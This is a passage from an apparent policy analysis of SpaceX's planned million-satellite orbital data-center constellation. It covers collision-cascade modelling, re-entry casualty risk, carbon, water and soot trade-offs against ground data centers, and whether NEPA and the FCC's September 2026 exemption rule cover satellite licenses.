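In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais proposed that collisions could become self-sustaining. Each collision makes fragments, some of which hit other satellites and make more. This chain reaction, now called "Kessler syndrome", depends on collisions creating fragments faster than air drag removes them. According to *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026), the European Space Agency warned in 2026 that it could eventually make some regions of space too dangerous to use.

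Lewis, who has worked with Kessler, calculated how many satellites a constellation can have before the number of fragments starts to increase. The limit is higher where the air is denser, and lower when the satellites are larger or each breakup produces more dangerous fragments. He distinguishes an "unstable" threshold, above which fragments increase until they level off at a higher number, from a "runaway" threshold, above which they increase without limit.

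Earlier versions of the model found that large parts of low Earth orbit had already passed the runaway threshold, but they assumed that no satellite could steer. Lewis now assumes that steering works perfectly and prevents 99 percent of collisions, that satellites last five years and that 1 percent of them fail. He also treats each constellation as if nothing else were in orbit. These are his results for the four American data-center applicants:

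| Constellation | Satellites planned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 1,000,000 | Runaway, whether the satellites are Starlink-sized or weigh 3 tons |
| Starcloud | about 88,000 | Below the runaway threshold if each weighs 50 kg like the company's first satellite, but just above it if mass and area double |
| Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Probably runaway, because both thresholds at 1,800 km are below eight satellites and Blue Origin plans at least 300 in each orbital plane |
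| Stampede | 20,000 | Unstable with satellites of about 490 kg, runaway with Starlink-sized ones |

The result for Starmind is the most reliable of the four, because the constellation is so far above its threshold that changing the satellites' size did not affect the result. SpaceX supplied the larger figures, 3 tons and 800 square meters. The other three results depend on guesses about satellites that the companies had barely described.

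Most of Lewis's assumptions favor the companies. He leaves out existing debris, imperfect steering and collisions between different constellations, all of which would lower the thresholds. His 1 percent failure rate counts against the companies, because he treats every failed satellite as drifting debris and few failed Starlinks have become that. "Runaway" here means unlimited growth over unlimited time, and the model gives no date by which an orbit would become unusable.

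Gopalan and Honnappa question whether growth would be unlimited, but their alternative is not much more comforting. They focus on the fact that avoidance gets harder as debris accumulates, because satellites and trackers have a limited capacity to process warnings. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a given fragment is

α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × q / (q + Q)

where q is the number of fragments, α₀ is the failure rate when there are hardly any, and Q measures how many the avoidance system can handle. With few fragments, α stays near α₀. When q equals Q, satellites fail to avoid about half of the fragments on a collision course.

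An orbit can have two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. If the launch rate exceeds a tipping point, the orbit moves to the high-debris state, and returning to the earlier launch rate does not reverse the change. In one set of illustrative examples, operators had to cut launches to 15 to 39 percent below the tipping point to recover. The most reliable satellites required the largest cut, because good steering lets an orbit fill up further before it reaches the tipping point. These examples do not describe any real constellation.

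In the model, the fragment count can stay low for some time after launches pass the tipping point, then jump. A regulator that licensed satellites in phases, approving each batch because debris had not yet increased, could therefore approve too many. Setting the limit in advance, based on the number of satellites, their failure rate and their altitude, would be safer.

### What NASA and the Secure World Foundation told the FCC

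NASA commented on three of the applications in the spring of 2026, and DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility quoted its comments in their petition. On March 4, NASA wrote that it was unclear whether SpaceX's plans were "scalable and sustainable" for so many satellites, and that the company's promises to limit debris "cannot be considered viable." It also asked for the satellites' orbits and launch schedule so it could work out when its own rockets could pass through safely.

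NASA's comments on the other two companies, Starcloud and Blue Origin, were mainly about missing information. On April 14 it wrote that uncertainty about Starcloud's plans made it harder to plan future NASA missions. On April 30 it said Blue Origin had provided too little technical detail to show that its safety measures would be sufficient. NASA did not ask the FCC to reject the idea of data centers in orbit.

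In its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), the Secure World Foundation praised SpaceX's record with Starlink but argued that the FCC's usual tests do not work for a million satellites. Under those tests, each satellite must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object and a 99 percent chance of successful disposal. A million satellites could pass and still produce up to 1,000 collisions and 10,000 failed disposals.

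The foundation wanted the FCC to make SpaceX calculate the risk for the whole constellation. It also suggested that the FCC license a demonstration first and allow more satellites only if the company met clear targets. It raised the same problem of accumulating risk with Starcloud's application. It told the FCC that Cowboy Space had offered only a general promise to limit debris instead of the numerical assessment the rules require.

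SpaceX welcomed NASA's comments and promised to share its launch schedule and orbital data under existing agreements. It said it would release satellites at low altitudes, check them there and raise only the working ones. Any that arrived broken would soon fall. Each satellite would carry enough propellant to reach its orbit, avoid collisions and dispose of itself. Starlink satellites already go through a similar check, which usually takes one to three days.

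SpaceX criticized its competitors more harshly, accusing Amazon and Viasat of assuming unrealistic failure rates to exaggerate the danger. It called Amazon's warning of a "wall of satellites" blocking other launches absurd. Starlink's record partly supports SpaceX on failure rates. But SpaceX did not provide the calculation the foundation had asked for. It said it would analyze the risk from dead satellites "as the satellite design matures and operational altitudes are selected."

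That is a normal way to develop a satellite, but it meant the FCC had to judge the safety of a million satellites before anyone had calculated it. The license partly reflects this, since four of the six permitted altitude bands are above 600 km and SpaceX still needs FCC approval of a debris plan before using them, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

### The chance that a fragment hits someone

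Titanium, steel and other materials that resist heat can survive re-entry. The chance that one satellite kills or seriously injures someone is tiny, but it accumulates. If each satellite has a chance p of causing a casualty, and n satellites come down independently, the chance of at least one casualty is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all n satellites come down harmlessly is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, the expected number of casualties is n × p.

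The petitioners cite two estimates for whole fleets. *Satellite Megaconstellations and Collective Casualty Risks* (2026), by Ewan Wright and colleagues, puts the chance of a casualty at 40 percent for fewer than 75,000 satellites. Solving the formula for p, the risk per satellite, gives an average of about 1 in 147,000, well within the usual limit of 1 in 10,000. The table applies the formula to Starmind, assuming its satellites last five years and all re-enter.

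| Risk from each satellite | 75,000 satellites | One year of Starmind (200,000) | Five years of Starmind (1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 147,000 | 40% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If each satellite in a fleet of a million posed the maximum casualty risk the usual standard allows, the fleet would be expected to cause 20 casualties a year. At the risk implied by Wright and colleagues, it would be expected to cause about 1.4 a year.

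The other estimate comes from a 2023 FAA report. The petitioners describe it as a risk "as high as 60 percent by 2035" from American constellations. The number is best understood as 0.6 expected casualties a year, which would make the chance of at least one in a year about 45 percent. The FAA assumed that pieces of Starlink satellites would reach the ground. SpaceX rejected the estimate at the time, saying it relied on an old study of another company's satellites.

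SpaceX said in its July report that its satellites pose "no calculable risk to life on the ground" because of how they burn up, and that it also aims their re-entries at unpopulated regions. It cannot aim a satellite that has lost control. The "no calculable risk" finding comes from a model of how a satellite breaks apart. Unless the risk from each satellite is exactly zero, it adds up across the fleet, so a million satellites require great confidence in that model. To keep the chance of a casualty below 1 percent over five years, the risk from each satellite would have to be below about 1 in 100 million.

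The evidence against SpaceX's claim is suggestive but incomplete. Citing Wright and colleagues, the petitioners say that about 40 percent of a satellite's mass can survive re-entry, and that 15 fragments of one Starlink may have done so. The 40 percent figure is hard to apply to satellites designed to burn up. The petitioners also mention debris that struck houses in Florida and North Carolina in 2024, but neither object came from a satellite constellation. The FCC could have resolved much of this uncertainty by requiring SpaceX to publish its breakup calculations for the data-center satellites, which will carry far more computing and cooling equipment than Starlinks.

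Making satellites burn up completely leaves more metal in the upper atmosphere. Steering intact satellites into a remote ocean would protect people without relying on complete burn-up, but surviving pieces would sink to the seabed. The petitioners note that international maritime bodies have little information about how space debris affects marine life.

### Which of these harms reach the United States

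Most of the damage from a collision would happen hundreds of kilometers above any country, threatening astronauts, other companies' satellites and future access to orbit. Americans would be affected indirectly, through lost communications or weather data. In Viasat's 2022 case, the court found one company's fear of debris too speculative to support a lawsuit. SpaceX argued in March that everything a satellite does in orbit, including leaving orbit, takes place outside the United States and is therefore not covered by NEPA.

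A fragment that lands on a house in Florida is much harder to describe that way. But the physical risk to Americans is modest. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if Starmind caused 1.4 casualties a year worldwide, the proportional US share would be one casualty about every 18 years. The true rate would probably be lower, because roughly half of the satellites would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator. Those satellites can come down only between about 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south latitude, a band that includes Hawaii, southern Texas and most of Florida but little else of the United States.

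A chain reaction of collisions in orbit would be the larger disaster, but fragments that reach the ground give the petitioners a more direct legal argument that a satellite license has effects on US soil.

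## Whether computing in orbit would spare the environment on the ground

SpaceX has told its environmental critics that building the same computers on the ground would do more harm. In its March filing, it called orbital data centers "the most environmentally responsible choice to meet surging AI demand." A satellite in orbit evaporates no cooling water, takes up no land, draws no power from a grid and burns no fossil fuel to run its computers, and nobody lives next to it.

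Data centers on the ground use a lot of electricity and water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated in December 2024 that American data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 billion by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent. The data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion.

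SpaceX told the FCC that it had "conducted extensive study" to make sure its plan was the most sustainable option, but cited no such study and gave no figures for the carbon or water it would save. Starcloud, another applicant with a commercial interest in orbital data centers, estimates that they could have a tenth of the carbon emissions of data centers on the ground, according to Scientific American.

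### Water and land at the launch site

Launching satellites uses water and disturbs land, even if running them does not. The FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* covers up to 44 Starship launches a year from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Those launches would use about 297 million gallons of water a year, or nearly 7 million each. At that rate, the 4,000 to 6,700 launches a year needed to maintain a million satellites would use 27 to 45 billion gallons, more than all American data centers consumed directly in 2023.

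The satellites would also do far more computing, running at about 120 gigawatts, compared with an average of 20 for the American data centers. Per gigawatt, the launches would use between a quarter and a half of the water that data centers consume directly, and 2 to 3 percent of the total when power generation is included. SpaceX is therefore right that computing in orbit would save water, though it would not eliminate water use.

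The claim about land is harder to assess. Sonic booms from the Florida launches and landings would make 28,595 acres outside the spaceport too noisy, by federal guidelines, for uses such as housing. Launches would delay affected flights by about 40 minutes on average. The FAA's *Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS Executive Summary* (2026) estimates that parts of the neighboring national seashore would close for the equivalent of up to 60 days a year. Maintaining the full fleet would take 90 to 150 launch sites as busy as the one in Florida, or fewer but much busier ones.

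### The carbon balance of one ton

Carbon dioxide is easier to compare, because the calculation can start with a single ton of satellite. The emissions it avoids are

avoided emissions = power per ton × hours of operation × emissions per kilowatt-hour on the ground

*SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit* (Zlatev, 2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's application that assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton. Over a five-year lifetime, or 43,800 hours, a ton would then provide 4.38 million kilowatt-hours of computing. But the AI1 averages 120 kilowatts and has an estimated mass of two tons, which works out to only 60 kilowatts per ton.

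Outside estimates of power per ton are lower still. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering assessment, projects "tens of kilograms per delivered kilowatt," compared with the 10 kilograms in SpaceX's application. In *Data centres in space leave the planet to save the planet*, the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, started with the weight of ordinary Nvidia servers and added three times as much for cooling, shielding and other equipment. Its figures work out at about 20 kilowatts per ton.

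Three sources of emissions count against the satellite:

- **Launch:** the FAA puts operating emissions for the 44 Starship launches at 210,662 tons of CO2 equivalent a year, or about 4,800 tons each. If a rocket carries 50 two-ton satellites, each ton's share is 48 tons. SpaceX's application assumes a payload of about 200 tons, as Space Connect reports, which would halve that share.
- **Re-entry:** nitrogen oxides add the equivalent of about 13 tons of CO2, by the estimate of Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025), in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*.
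- **Manufacturing:** the same study gives 615 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt of solar panels. The calculation leaves out the chips, because a data center on the ground needs them too. It also leaves out the satellite's frame and radiators, and the building and cooling plant on the ground.

The table compares the total with three kinds of power on the ground. Natural gas emits about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, the figure used in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025). The average US grid emits about 310 grams, based on the Carbon Trust's numbers. Ohs and colleagues calculate 34 grams for solar panels with batteries.

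| Computing power per ton of satellite | Emitted by launch, re-entry and panels | Avoided: natural gas | Avoided: average US grid | Avoided: solar with batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (SpaceX's application) | 123 tons | 2,190 tons | 1,360 tons | 149 tons |
| 60 kW (AI1) | 98 tons | 1,310 tons | 815 tons | 89 tons |
| 20 kW (Carbon Trust's masses) | 73 tons | 440 tons | 270 tons | 30 tons |

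Over five years, a ton of AI1 that replaced computing on the average US grid would avoid about eight times the emissions it caused, and so would each replacement. The Carbon Trust cites reports that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, but even in one year a ton of AI1 would avoid 163 tons of emissions, more than the 98 tons it caused. Launching 38 percent more hardware to make up for failures, as Forethought suggests operators might, would raise the emissions caused to at most 135 tons. A satellite with only 20 kilowatts per ton would take about 16 months to break even. However, the AI1 would save no emissions compared with computing powered by solar and batteries on the ground.

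The launch estimate is the least certain number. Andrew Wilson of Glasgow Caledonian University puts one Starship launch at 76,000 tons of CO2 equivalent, 16 times the FAA's figure, according to *How environmentally friendly is SpaceX's Starship?* on Space.com. Ohs and colleagues calculate that burning the methane in one Starship produces only about 2,800 tons of CO2, so most of Wilson's total must come from other sources, such as making the rocket and its propellant or effects at high altitude. If Wilson is right, an AI1 would cause about 810 tons of emissions per ton of satellite, and its advantage over the US grid would disappear.

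### Why the published studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing orbit with different sources of ground power. The Carbon Trust estimates that launching a 5-gigawatt data center would take 2,000 Starship flights and emit 7 million tons of CO2 equivalent, while running it on the US grid would emit 13.5 million tons every year. By those figures, avoiding the grid emissions would offset the launch emissions in about six months. The Carbon Trust calls orbital data centers "climate madness," but that verdict depends on comparing them with data centers on Nordic grids that emit almost nothing.

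Ohs and colleagues, at Saarland University in Germany and the French public research institute Inria, also conclude that computing in orbit has a larger footprint. They estimate that power for a satellite launched by Starship causes 52 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 34 for a computer on the ground with its own solar panels and batteries. But power from the average US grid causes about six times as much per kilowatt-hour as the satellite's.

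The study's satellite also carries a battery for its passes through the Earth's shadow, and that battery accounts for nearly 46 of the 52 grams. The solar panels alone account for 6.3 grams in orbit, compared with 14 on the ground, because they collect more sunlight in space. A satellite that stays in sunlight all year could do without most of the battery. Without any battery, the study's figures imply that a processor in orbit would have about a third of the footprint of one on the ground. That estimate understates the footprint in orbit, because the model omits radiators and the satellite's frame, but it still means that the study's conclusion does not apply to SpaceX's Sun-synchronous satellites. The conclusion applies better to the half of the fleet in 30-degree orbits.

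Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026) applied the same model to AI hardware in *Orbital AI Computing*. For an Nvidia server launched on Starship, they found emissions of 162 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times the ground figure. They acknowledge that the model has no option for grid power. Using grid power for the ground server would reverse the result, since the server would cause about 108 tons of emissions over five years in orbit and about 138 tons on the average US grid. Their figure for launch and re-entry emissions per kilogram is also about four times that of Ohs and colleagues. They do not explain the difference, although they report reproducing the earlier results exactly.

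The most demanding condition for success comes from ASCEND, a feasibility study that the European Commission paid for and space companies carried out. The satellite maker Thales Alenia Space led the group, which included Airbus and the rocket maker ArianeGroup, and the consultancy Carbone 4 did the carbon analysis. Carbone 4's *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* reports that computing in orbit would significantly cut emissions only with a rocket whose life-cycle emissions per kilogram of payload were a tenth of the present level. Getting the equipment into orbit caused more than 70 percent of the footprint.

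The estimates in the tether proposal are much more optimistic: launching a 2-kilowatt computer on Starship would emit 330 kilograms of CO2, while running it on gas power on the ground would emit about 8,000 kilograms a year. But the launch estimate is based on a total weight of 10 kilograms, or 200 kilowatts per ton, which is twice the ratio in SpaceX's application.

### Effects that a carbon count leaves out

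Even if computing in orbit emitted less CO2, it would not necessarily be better for the climate. Carbone 4 left out emissions into the upper atmosphere, and Ohs and colleagues left out aluminum oxide because they had no way to convert its effect into an amount of CO2. The Center for Space Environmentalism told the FCC that SpaceX was offering "a false trade-off that exports terrestrial industrial costs to the upper atmosphere."

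Rocket soot could affect the climate more than everything in the carbon table. A million AI1s that replaced computing on the US grid would avoid about 330 million tons of CO2 a year. Over ten years, that is about 0.13 percent of the roughly 2.6 trillion tons people have emitted since 1850, and it would reduce radiative forcing by about 3 milliwatts per square meter. If methane makes 1 percent as much soot as kerosene, scaling up Ryan and colleagues' results gives a forcing of at least 30 milliwatts per square meter from the launches. The soot would roughly cancel the benefit of the avoided CO2 if methane makes a thousandth as much soot as kerosene.

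This comparison is rough, because forcing from soot does not warm the ground by a matching amount. Soot also falls out of the atmosphere within years, while the avoided CO2 keeps adding up as long as the satellites operate. But nobody can say whether the full fleet would help or harm the climate until someone measures Starship's soot.

### Whether orbit would replace anything

The carbon savings also depend on some data center on the ground not being built or not running. If a company launches satellites and builds just as much on the ground, the launches only add emissions. For an AI1 compared with the US grid, orbital computing would reduce CO2 only if more than 12 percent of it replaced computing on the ground. With 20 kilowatts per ton, that threshold would be 27 percent.

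Those thresholds are low, but they are harder to meet if SpaceX's commercial argument is right. The company says that orbit is attractive because electricity on Earth is scarce. If a shortage of electricity limits AI, the chips sent to orbit could not have run on the ground, so they replace nothing. The savings are real if chips are the scarce resource, because each one SpaceX launches is one fewer for a data center on Earth. SpaceX cannot fully rely on both arguments at once. Carbone 4 adds that easier access to computing could increase total use, an effect it did not study.

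Critics also object to comparing satellites with today's grid. A company with enough money to launch a data center could buy solar panels and batteries instead, and the table shows that the two options have roughly the same carbon footprint. The Carbon Trust estimates that 2,000 launches at $90 million each would cost $180 billion, about a quarter of what the world invested in renewable energy in the previous year. SpaceX could reply that money is not the obstacle, because a solar farm needs land, permits and often a grid connection, and that companies in a hurry will burn gas. That argument is fair for the next few years but weaker for the full fleet, which SpaceX could not build until regulators allowed many times more launches than they do now.

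### How many satellites would fly

If high costs keep orbital computing small, they will limit its benefits as well as its harm. *Orbital Data Centers* finds that satellites could compete with ordinary data centers only if they were light, long-lived, busy and very cheap to build and launch, and if their users needed little communication with the ground. Google's team estimates that launch prices must fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035, according to Scientific American. The Carbon Trust's figures imply about $700. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket likely to make large-scale computing in orbit possible in the near term.

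With the launches regulators have already cleared, SpaceX could sustain 22,000 to 36,000 AI1 satellites, which would supply 2.6 to 4.3 gigawatts. American data centers may need an average of 37 to 66 gigawatts by 2028, so the satellites would cover 4 to 12 percent of that and give power grids a little relief. The full million satellites would supply about two to three times the projected American demand, but they would require thousands of launches a year, which carry risks for the atmosphere.

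### How an impact statement would handle the question

An environmental impact statement would have to consider SpaceX's argument. Since 2023, NEPA has explicitly required agencies to analyze the environmental harm of not going ahead with a project. If refusing a license would lead companies to build more gas-powered data centers, the emissions and water use of those data centers belong in the analysis. A statement can also count other benefits. In its statement on Starship, the FAA noted the jobs and income the launches would bring to Florida.

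The FAA defined "no action" at Kennedy Space Center to include other activity that would continue there, such as projects in published plans or already under environmental review. The FCC could use the same test to decide which ground data centers would be built without the satellites. It would then have to estimate how many of them the satellites would replace, which would give SpaceX a reason to produce its "extensive study."

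The FAA concluded that not licensing the launches would be better for the environment, but approved them because Congress had told it to promote commercial spaceflight. The FCC could likewise approve a million satellites even if it found that a smaller fleet, or none, would do less harm.

An agency can also avoid the hardest comparisons. It only has to consider alternatives that meet the project's stated purpose, and the FAA used that rule to exclude every other launch site. If the FCC defined the purpose as computing in orbit, it would not have to study solar-powered data centers on the ground as an alternative. The FAA also cut back its analysis of climate change and cumulative effects, citing executive orders and Supreme Court decisions. It declined to estimate what airspace closures would cost airlines because it considered the answer too speculative. The FCC could give the same reason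 for not estimating how many ground data centers the satellites would replace, though the environmental case for orbit depends on that number.

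## Whether environmental law reaches satellites, and the FCC's September 2026 rule

NEPA does not cover agency decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States." Congress added that clause to the definition of a major federal action in 2023 (42 U.S.C. § 4336e). If the clause covers a satellite license, the FCC does not have to apply a categorical exclusion or prepare an environmental assessment or impact statement, however many satellites the license allows.

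The federal appeals court in Washington has decided two Starlink cases, and neither settled whether NEPA applies to satellites. In 2022 the court ruled only that the challengers could not sue, and in 2024 it upheld a license for which the FCC had considered the environmental objections. SpaceX overstated these decisions when it told the FCC that the court had already affirmed that NEPA does not apply. Aerospace Corporation (2025), a nonprofit that does space research for the US government, calls the law's application to space activities "frequently ambiguous." Each agency decides which of its actions need an environmental study.

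### The argument that space lies outside the United States

In August 2025 the FCC proposed to exempt space operations under the 2023 clause. All three commissioners, including the Democrat, Anna Gomez, approved the proposal (FCC, 2025). Their vote opened a round of public comment and did not commit them to a final rule. The FCC acted partly at the request of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, and much of the proceeding concerned towers and antennas on the ground.

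Eight satellite operators, including Iridium, SES and AST SpaceMobile, filed jointly in favor of the exemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review*. SpaceX and Amazon supported it separately. The attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia opposed the FCC's plan.

In March 2026 SpaceX applied the same argument to its data centers. It called everything a satellite does in orbit, including leaving orbit, "inarguably extraterritorial." SpaceX reasoned that because no country can claim sovereignty over outer space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, what happens there happens outside the United States.

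The treaty establishes where a working satellite is, but the clause depends on where a decision's effects occur, and a satellite 700 km up can reflect sunlight onto Arizona. SpaceX's inclusion of re-entry is even harder to defend, because a re-entering satellite leaves space and burns up in the air above some part of the Earth.

James Dunstan, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, argued that Congress would have mentioned space if it had wanted NEPA to apply there. Congress passed the law a few months after the first Moon landing and two years after the Senate ratified the Outer Space Treaty. That is a reasonable argument against studying the effects of a mine on the Moon, but opponents of the data centers are asking about effects in the United States.

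In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* (1993), the appeals court in Washington also applied NEPA to Antarctica, which no country owns, and held that the National Science Foundation had to comply with the law before burning food waste there. The 2023 clause may have reversed that result, since the smoke would have stayed far from the United States. If it did, it made the location of the effects decisive, and that test is less helpful to a company whose satellites pass over the country every day.

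### The word "entirely"

A week later, PEER answered SpaceX with its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). PEER argued that Congress had excluded from review only decisions whose effects all lie outside the country. On that reading, a license for something that operates elsewhere still needs review if it has a recognizable effect inside the country. Earthjustice relied on the same statutory wording when it wrote the July petition.

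This is the natural reading, because Congress excluded only decisions with effects "entirely" outside the United States, when it could have written "mainly" or "directly." The opponents therefore need to show only one real effect on American soil or in American air, but they must also show that the license would cause it.

Reflected sunlight is the strongest example of an environmental effect for those seeking a review. PEER pointed out that in a 2021 Starlink order the FCC had assumed "out of an abundance of caution" that NEPA applied. In a 2024 order on another Starlink application, the agency discussed how reflected sunlight might affect "the human environment," a phrase from NEPA, and imposed measures to limit it. SpaceX answered the general argument about light by noting that the FCC had once questioned whether reflected natural sunlight could count as an environmental effect.

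That doubt is hard to reconcile with how courts treat scenery. PEER cited a 2019 case in which the appeals court in Washington required an impact statement for a power line across the James River in Virginia, in significant part because the line would spoil a historic view. NEPA's statement of purpose also refers to "esthetically and culturally pleasing surroundings." If the sight of pylons can significantly affect the environment, the sight of thousands of satellites moving across the sky might too.

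SpaceX's own case for the project creates another difficulty. The company claims that computing in orbit would save water and reduce pollution, and many of those benefits would occur in the United States. They are environmental effects too, since the clause covers "effects," not just harms. SpaceX could answer that the benefits are too indirect to count, but then the FCC should not count them in favor of the license either.

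The opponents' other reading of the clause is weaker. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the objects it registers and sends into space. Some commenters, including the Secure World Foundation, cited those treaty rights and duties to argue that activities in orbit were within US jurisdiction. The FCC replied that "jurisdiction" in the clause means territory. The FCC is probably right, because Congress was defining "extraterritorial" activities there.

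### Whether the FCC regulates only radio

Supporters of the exemption also argue that the FCC's job is to manage radio frequencies, not the environmental effects of satellites. SpaceX wrote that the agency would have no jurisdiction to set brightness limits. If so, studying brightness would be of little use. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a truck-safety agency did not have to study pollution from Mexican trucks, because it had no power to keep the trucks out of the country.

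The FCC has much more power over satellites than that agency had over the trucks. It can refuse a license or, as it did with Starlink in 2022, approve fewer satellites and attach conditions. Even if it could not tell SpaceX what paint to use on its satellites, it could decide the number of satellites, and the damage to astronomy and the atmosphere depends heavily on that number.

The 1986 exclusion still covered satellites in March. SpaceX argued that even if NEPA applied, objectors had to show both a possible significant effect and "extraordinary circumstances." The FCC's own rule, section 1.1307(c), required only the possible effect. SpaceX took the second requirement partly from a White House council regulation that the government had withdrawn a year earlier.

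### What the FAA's launch reviews cover

SpaceX argued that the FAA, NASA and the military already study launches, and that a second study by the FCC would waste time. PEER agreed that agencies should not repeat one another's work. But the FAA does not study what satellites do in orbit, and the FCC cannot cite a review of one part of a project as a review of another. PEER suggested that the two agencies write a joint study.

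PEER is right on this point. The FAA's reviews cover the effects of launches from a particular site, for the number of launches its operator requests. They leave out a satellite's brightness and the metal it releases when it burns up. The launches cleared so far are also a small fraction of those a million satellites would need.

The most relevant court decision on launch licenses is *Center for Biological Diversity v. FAA* (2025). Environmental groups challenged the FAA's approval of Starship launches from Boca Chica, on the Texas coast next to a wildlife refuge. The FAA had written an environmental assessment and concluded that measures to reduce the harm made a full impact statement unnecessary. Carl Nichols, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled for the agency.

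The decision helps both sides. It shows that courts now give an agency wide freedom once it has studied a project, even one involving the largest rocket ever built. But the FAA had treated its license for a rocket operated by a private company as an action that NEPA covered, and the FCC's license for the same company's satellites is similar. The case also suggests that the FCC could have written an assessment of the data centers, found the effects acceptable, and had a good chance of defending the result.

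Future launch reviews may be less thorough. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to use its powers to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews of launch and re-entry licenses. He told the department to consider new categorical exclusions and to look for functions that NEPA does not cover. If the FAA eliminates reviews for large launch sites under that order, the FCC will be relying on studies that the FAA no longer does.

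### How remote a harm can be

The remaining argument, that the harms are too far removed from the license, draws on *Seven County*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Opponents said the board should have looked more closely at the extra drilling the line would encourage and at the refining of the oil hundreds of miles away.

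The justices ruled for the board. They held that an agency has to study the project in front of it, and that a separate project "breaks the chain" of causation, even if it is foreseeable. An agency's choices about the depth and breadth of a study stand if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness."

The FCC could use this ruling to leave out a gas plant that powers a satellite factory, or perhaps a rocket that another agency licenses. The ruling is a poor reason to leave out the satellites themselves, because a satellite that reflects sunlight or burns up after five years is part of the constellation, not a separate project. In the same opinion, the Court accepted that NEPA may cover a project's own effects when they occur later or far away, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream or emissions that drift downwind. Metal drifting down from a satellite is closer to those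 examples than to an oil well at the other end of a railroad.

The board had also written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The justices were deciding how much an agency must study once NEPA applies. They did not rule that an agency can skip the study entirely when an effect is hard to assess.

### The approval of a mirror satellite

In July, before the commissioners had decided on the 2025 proposal, the chief of the FCC's Space Bureau authorized Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite and treated the project as outside NEPA (*Order and Authorization*, 2026).

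Reflect Orbital's mirror is an extreme case for the view that a satellite's effects stay in space, because the company wants to sell the sunlight it reflects to the ground. A data center reflects sunlight only as a side effect, which its operator would rather avoid. If NEPA does not cover a satellite built to illuminate the Earth, no NEPA objection about skyglow from a data center could succeed. One test mirror might still have a negligible effect, but an environmental assessment could have established that without deciding where space begins.

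On August 6, the petitioners asked the commissioners to overturn the approval. Eight weeks later, the commissioners adopted the Bureau's general position for all satellites.

### The rule of September 30

The commissioners voted at the FCC's monthly meeting, where they also opened more radio spectrum to satellite broadband (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) lists the exemption for space activities first among the day's decisions. The FCC had explained its reasoning in a September 9 draft order, which the commissioners could still change before they voted.

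Under the draft, "the launch, deployment, and operation of space stations" are not major federal actions. (The FCC calls any satellite that uses radio a space station.) The exemption also covers removing debris, repairing satellites and what the FCC calls "activities still to be imagined." The agency therefore decided in advance, without examining what a particular constellation would do, that no commercial activity in space could need an environmental study from the FCC.

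It gave two main reasons, and presented each as sufficient without the other.

**Effects outside the country.** The FCC agreed with SpaceX that space is not US territory. It addressed light pollution with a sentence from SpaceX's comments, which said the "immediate effect" of a license is on the operation of satellites in space. But Congress did not write the word "immediate" into the law. Agencies reviewing a permit for a smokestack study the smoke, even though the permit's immediate effect is that someone builds the smokestack.

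The FCC supported this step with a 2025 decision by a federal court in Kansas, *Hoffman v. United States Department of Treasury*, which held that a federal action "stops where the federal control stops." The quotation gives the FCC little support, because the extraterritorial clause is about effects and the court was explaining what counts as the government's own action. In the passage that the FCC quotes, the court accepted that what third parties do "may be an effect of a federal action."

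The FCC wrote that DarkSky and others had offered only a "vague and attenuated specter" of possible effects on the atmosphere, and had shown no actual effect within the United States. Better evidence was available by then, including the spacecraft metals that Murphy and colleagues had found on their flights from Alaska. The significance of those metals is unknown, and the FCC says elsewhere in the draft that such uncertainty is a reason for an assessment.

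The FCC's strongest authority was *Friends of the Earth v. Export-Import Bank*, which the appeals court in Washington issued in August 2026, six weeks before the FCC voted. Opponents of a federal bank's support for a natural gas project in Mozambique argued that the project's carbon emissions would affect the United States. The judges thought the claim was unlikely to succeed, because "indirect domestic effects" of that kind were not enough. They required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the decision and an effect inside the country.

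That ruling is an obstacle for the claims about ozone and climate. Like carbon dioxide, pollution from satellites spreads around the world before it does damage in any particular place. But satellites, unlike a gas plant in Mozambique, would pass over the United States, and some would burn up there. The ruling is also less relevant to light, which reaches the observer directly from the satellite within a few thousandths of a second.

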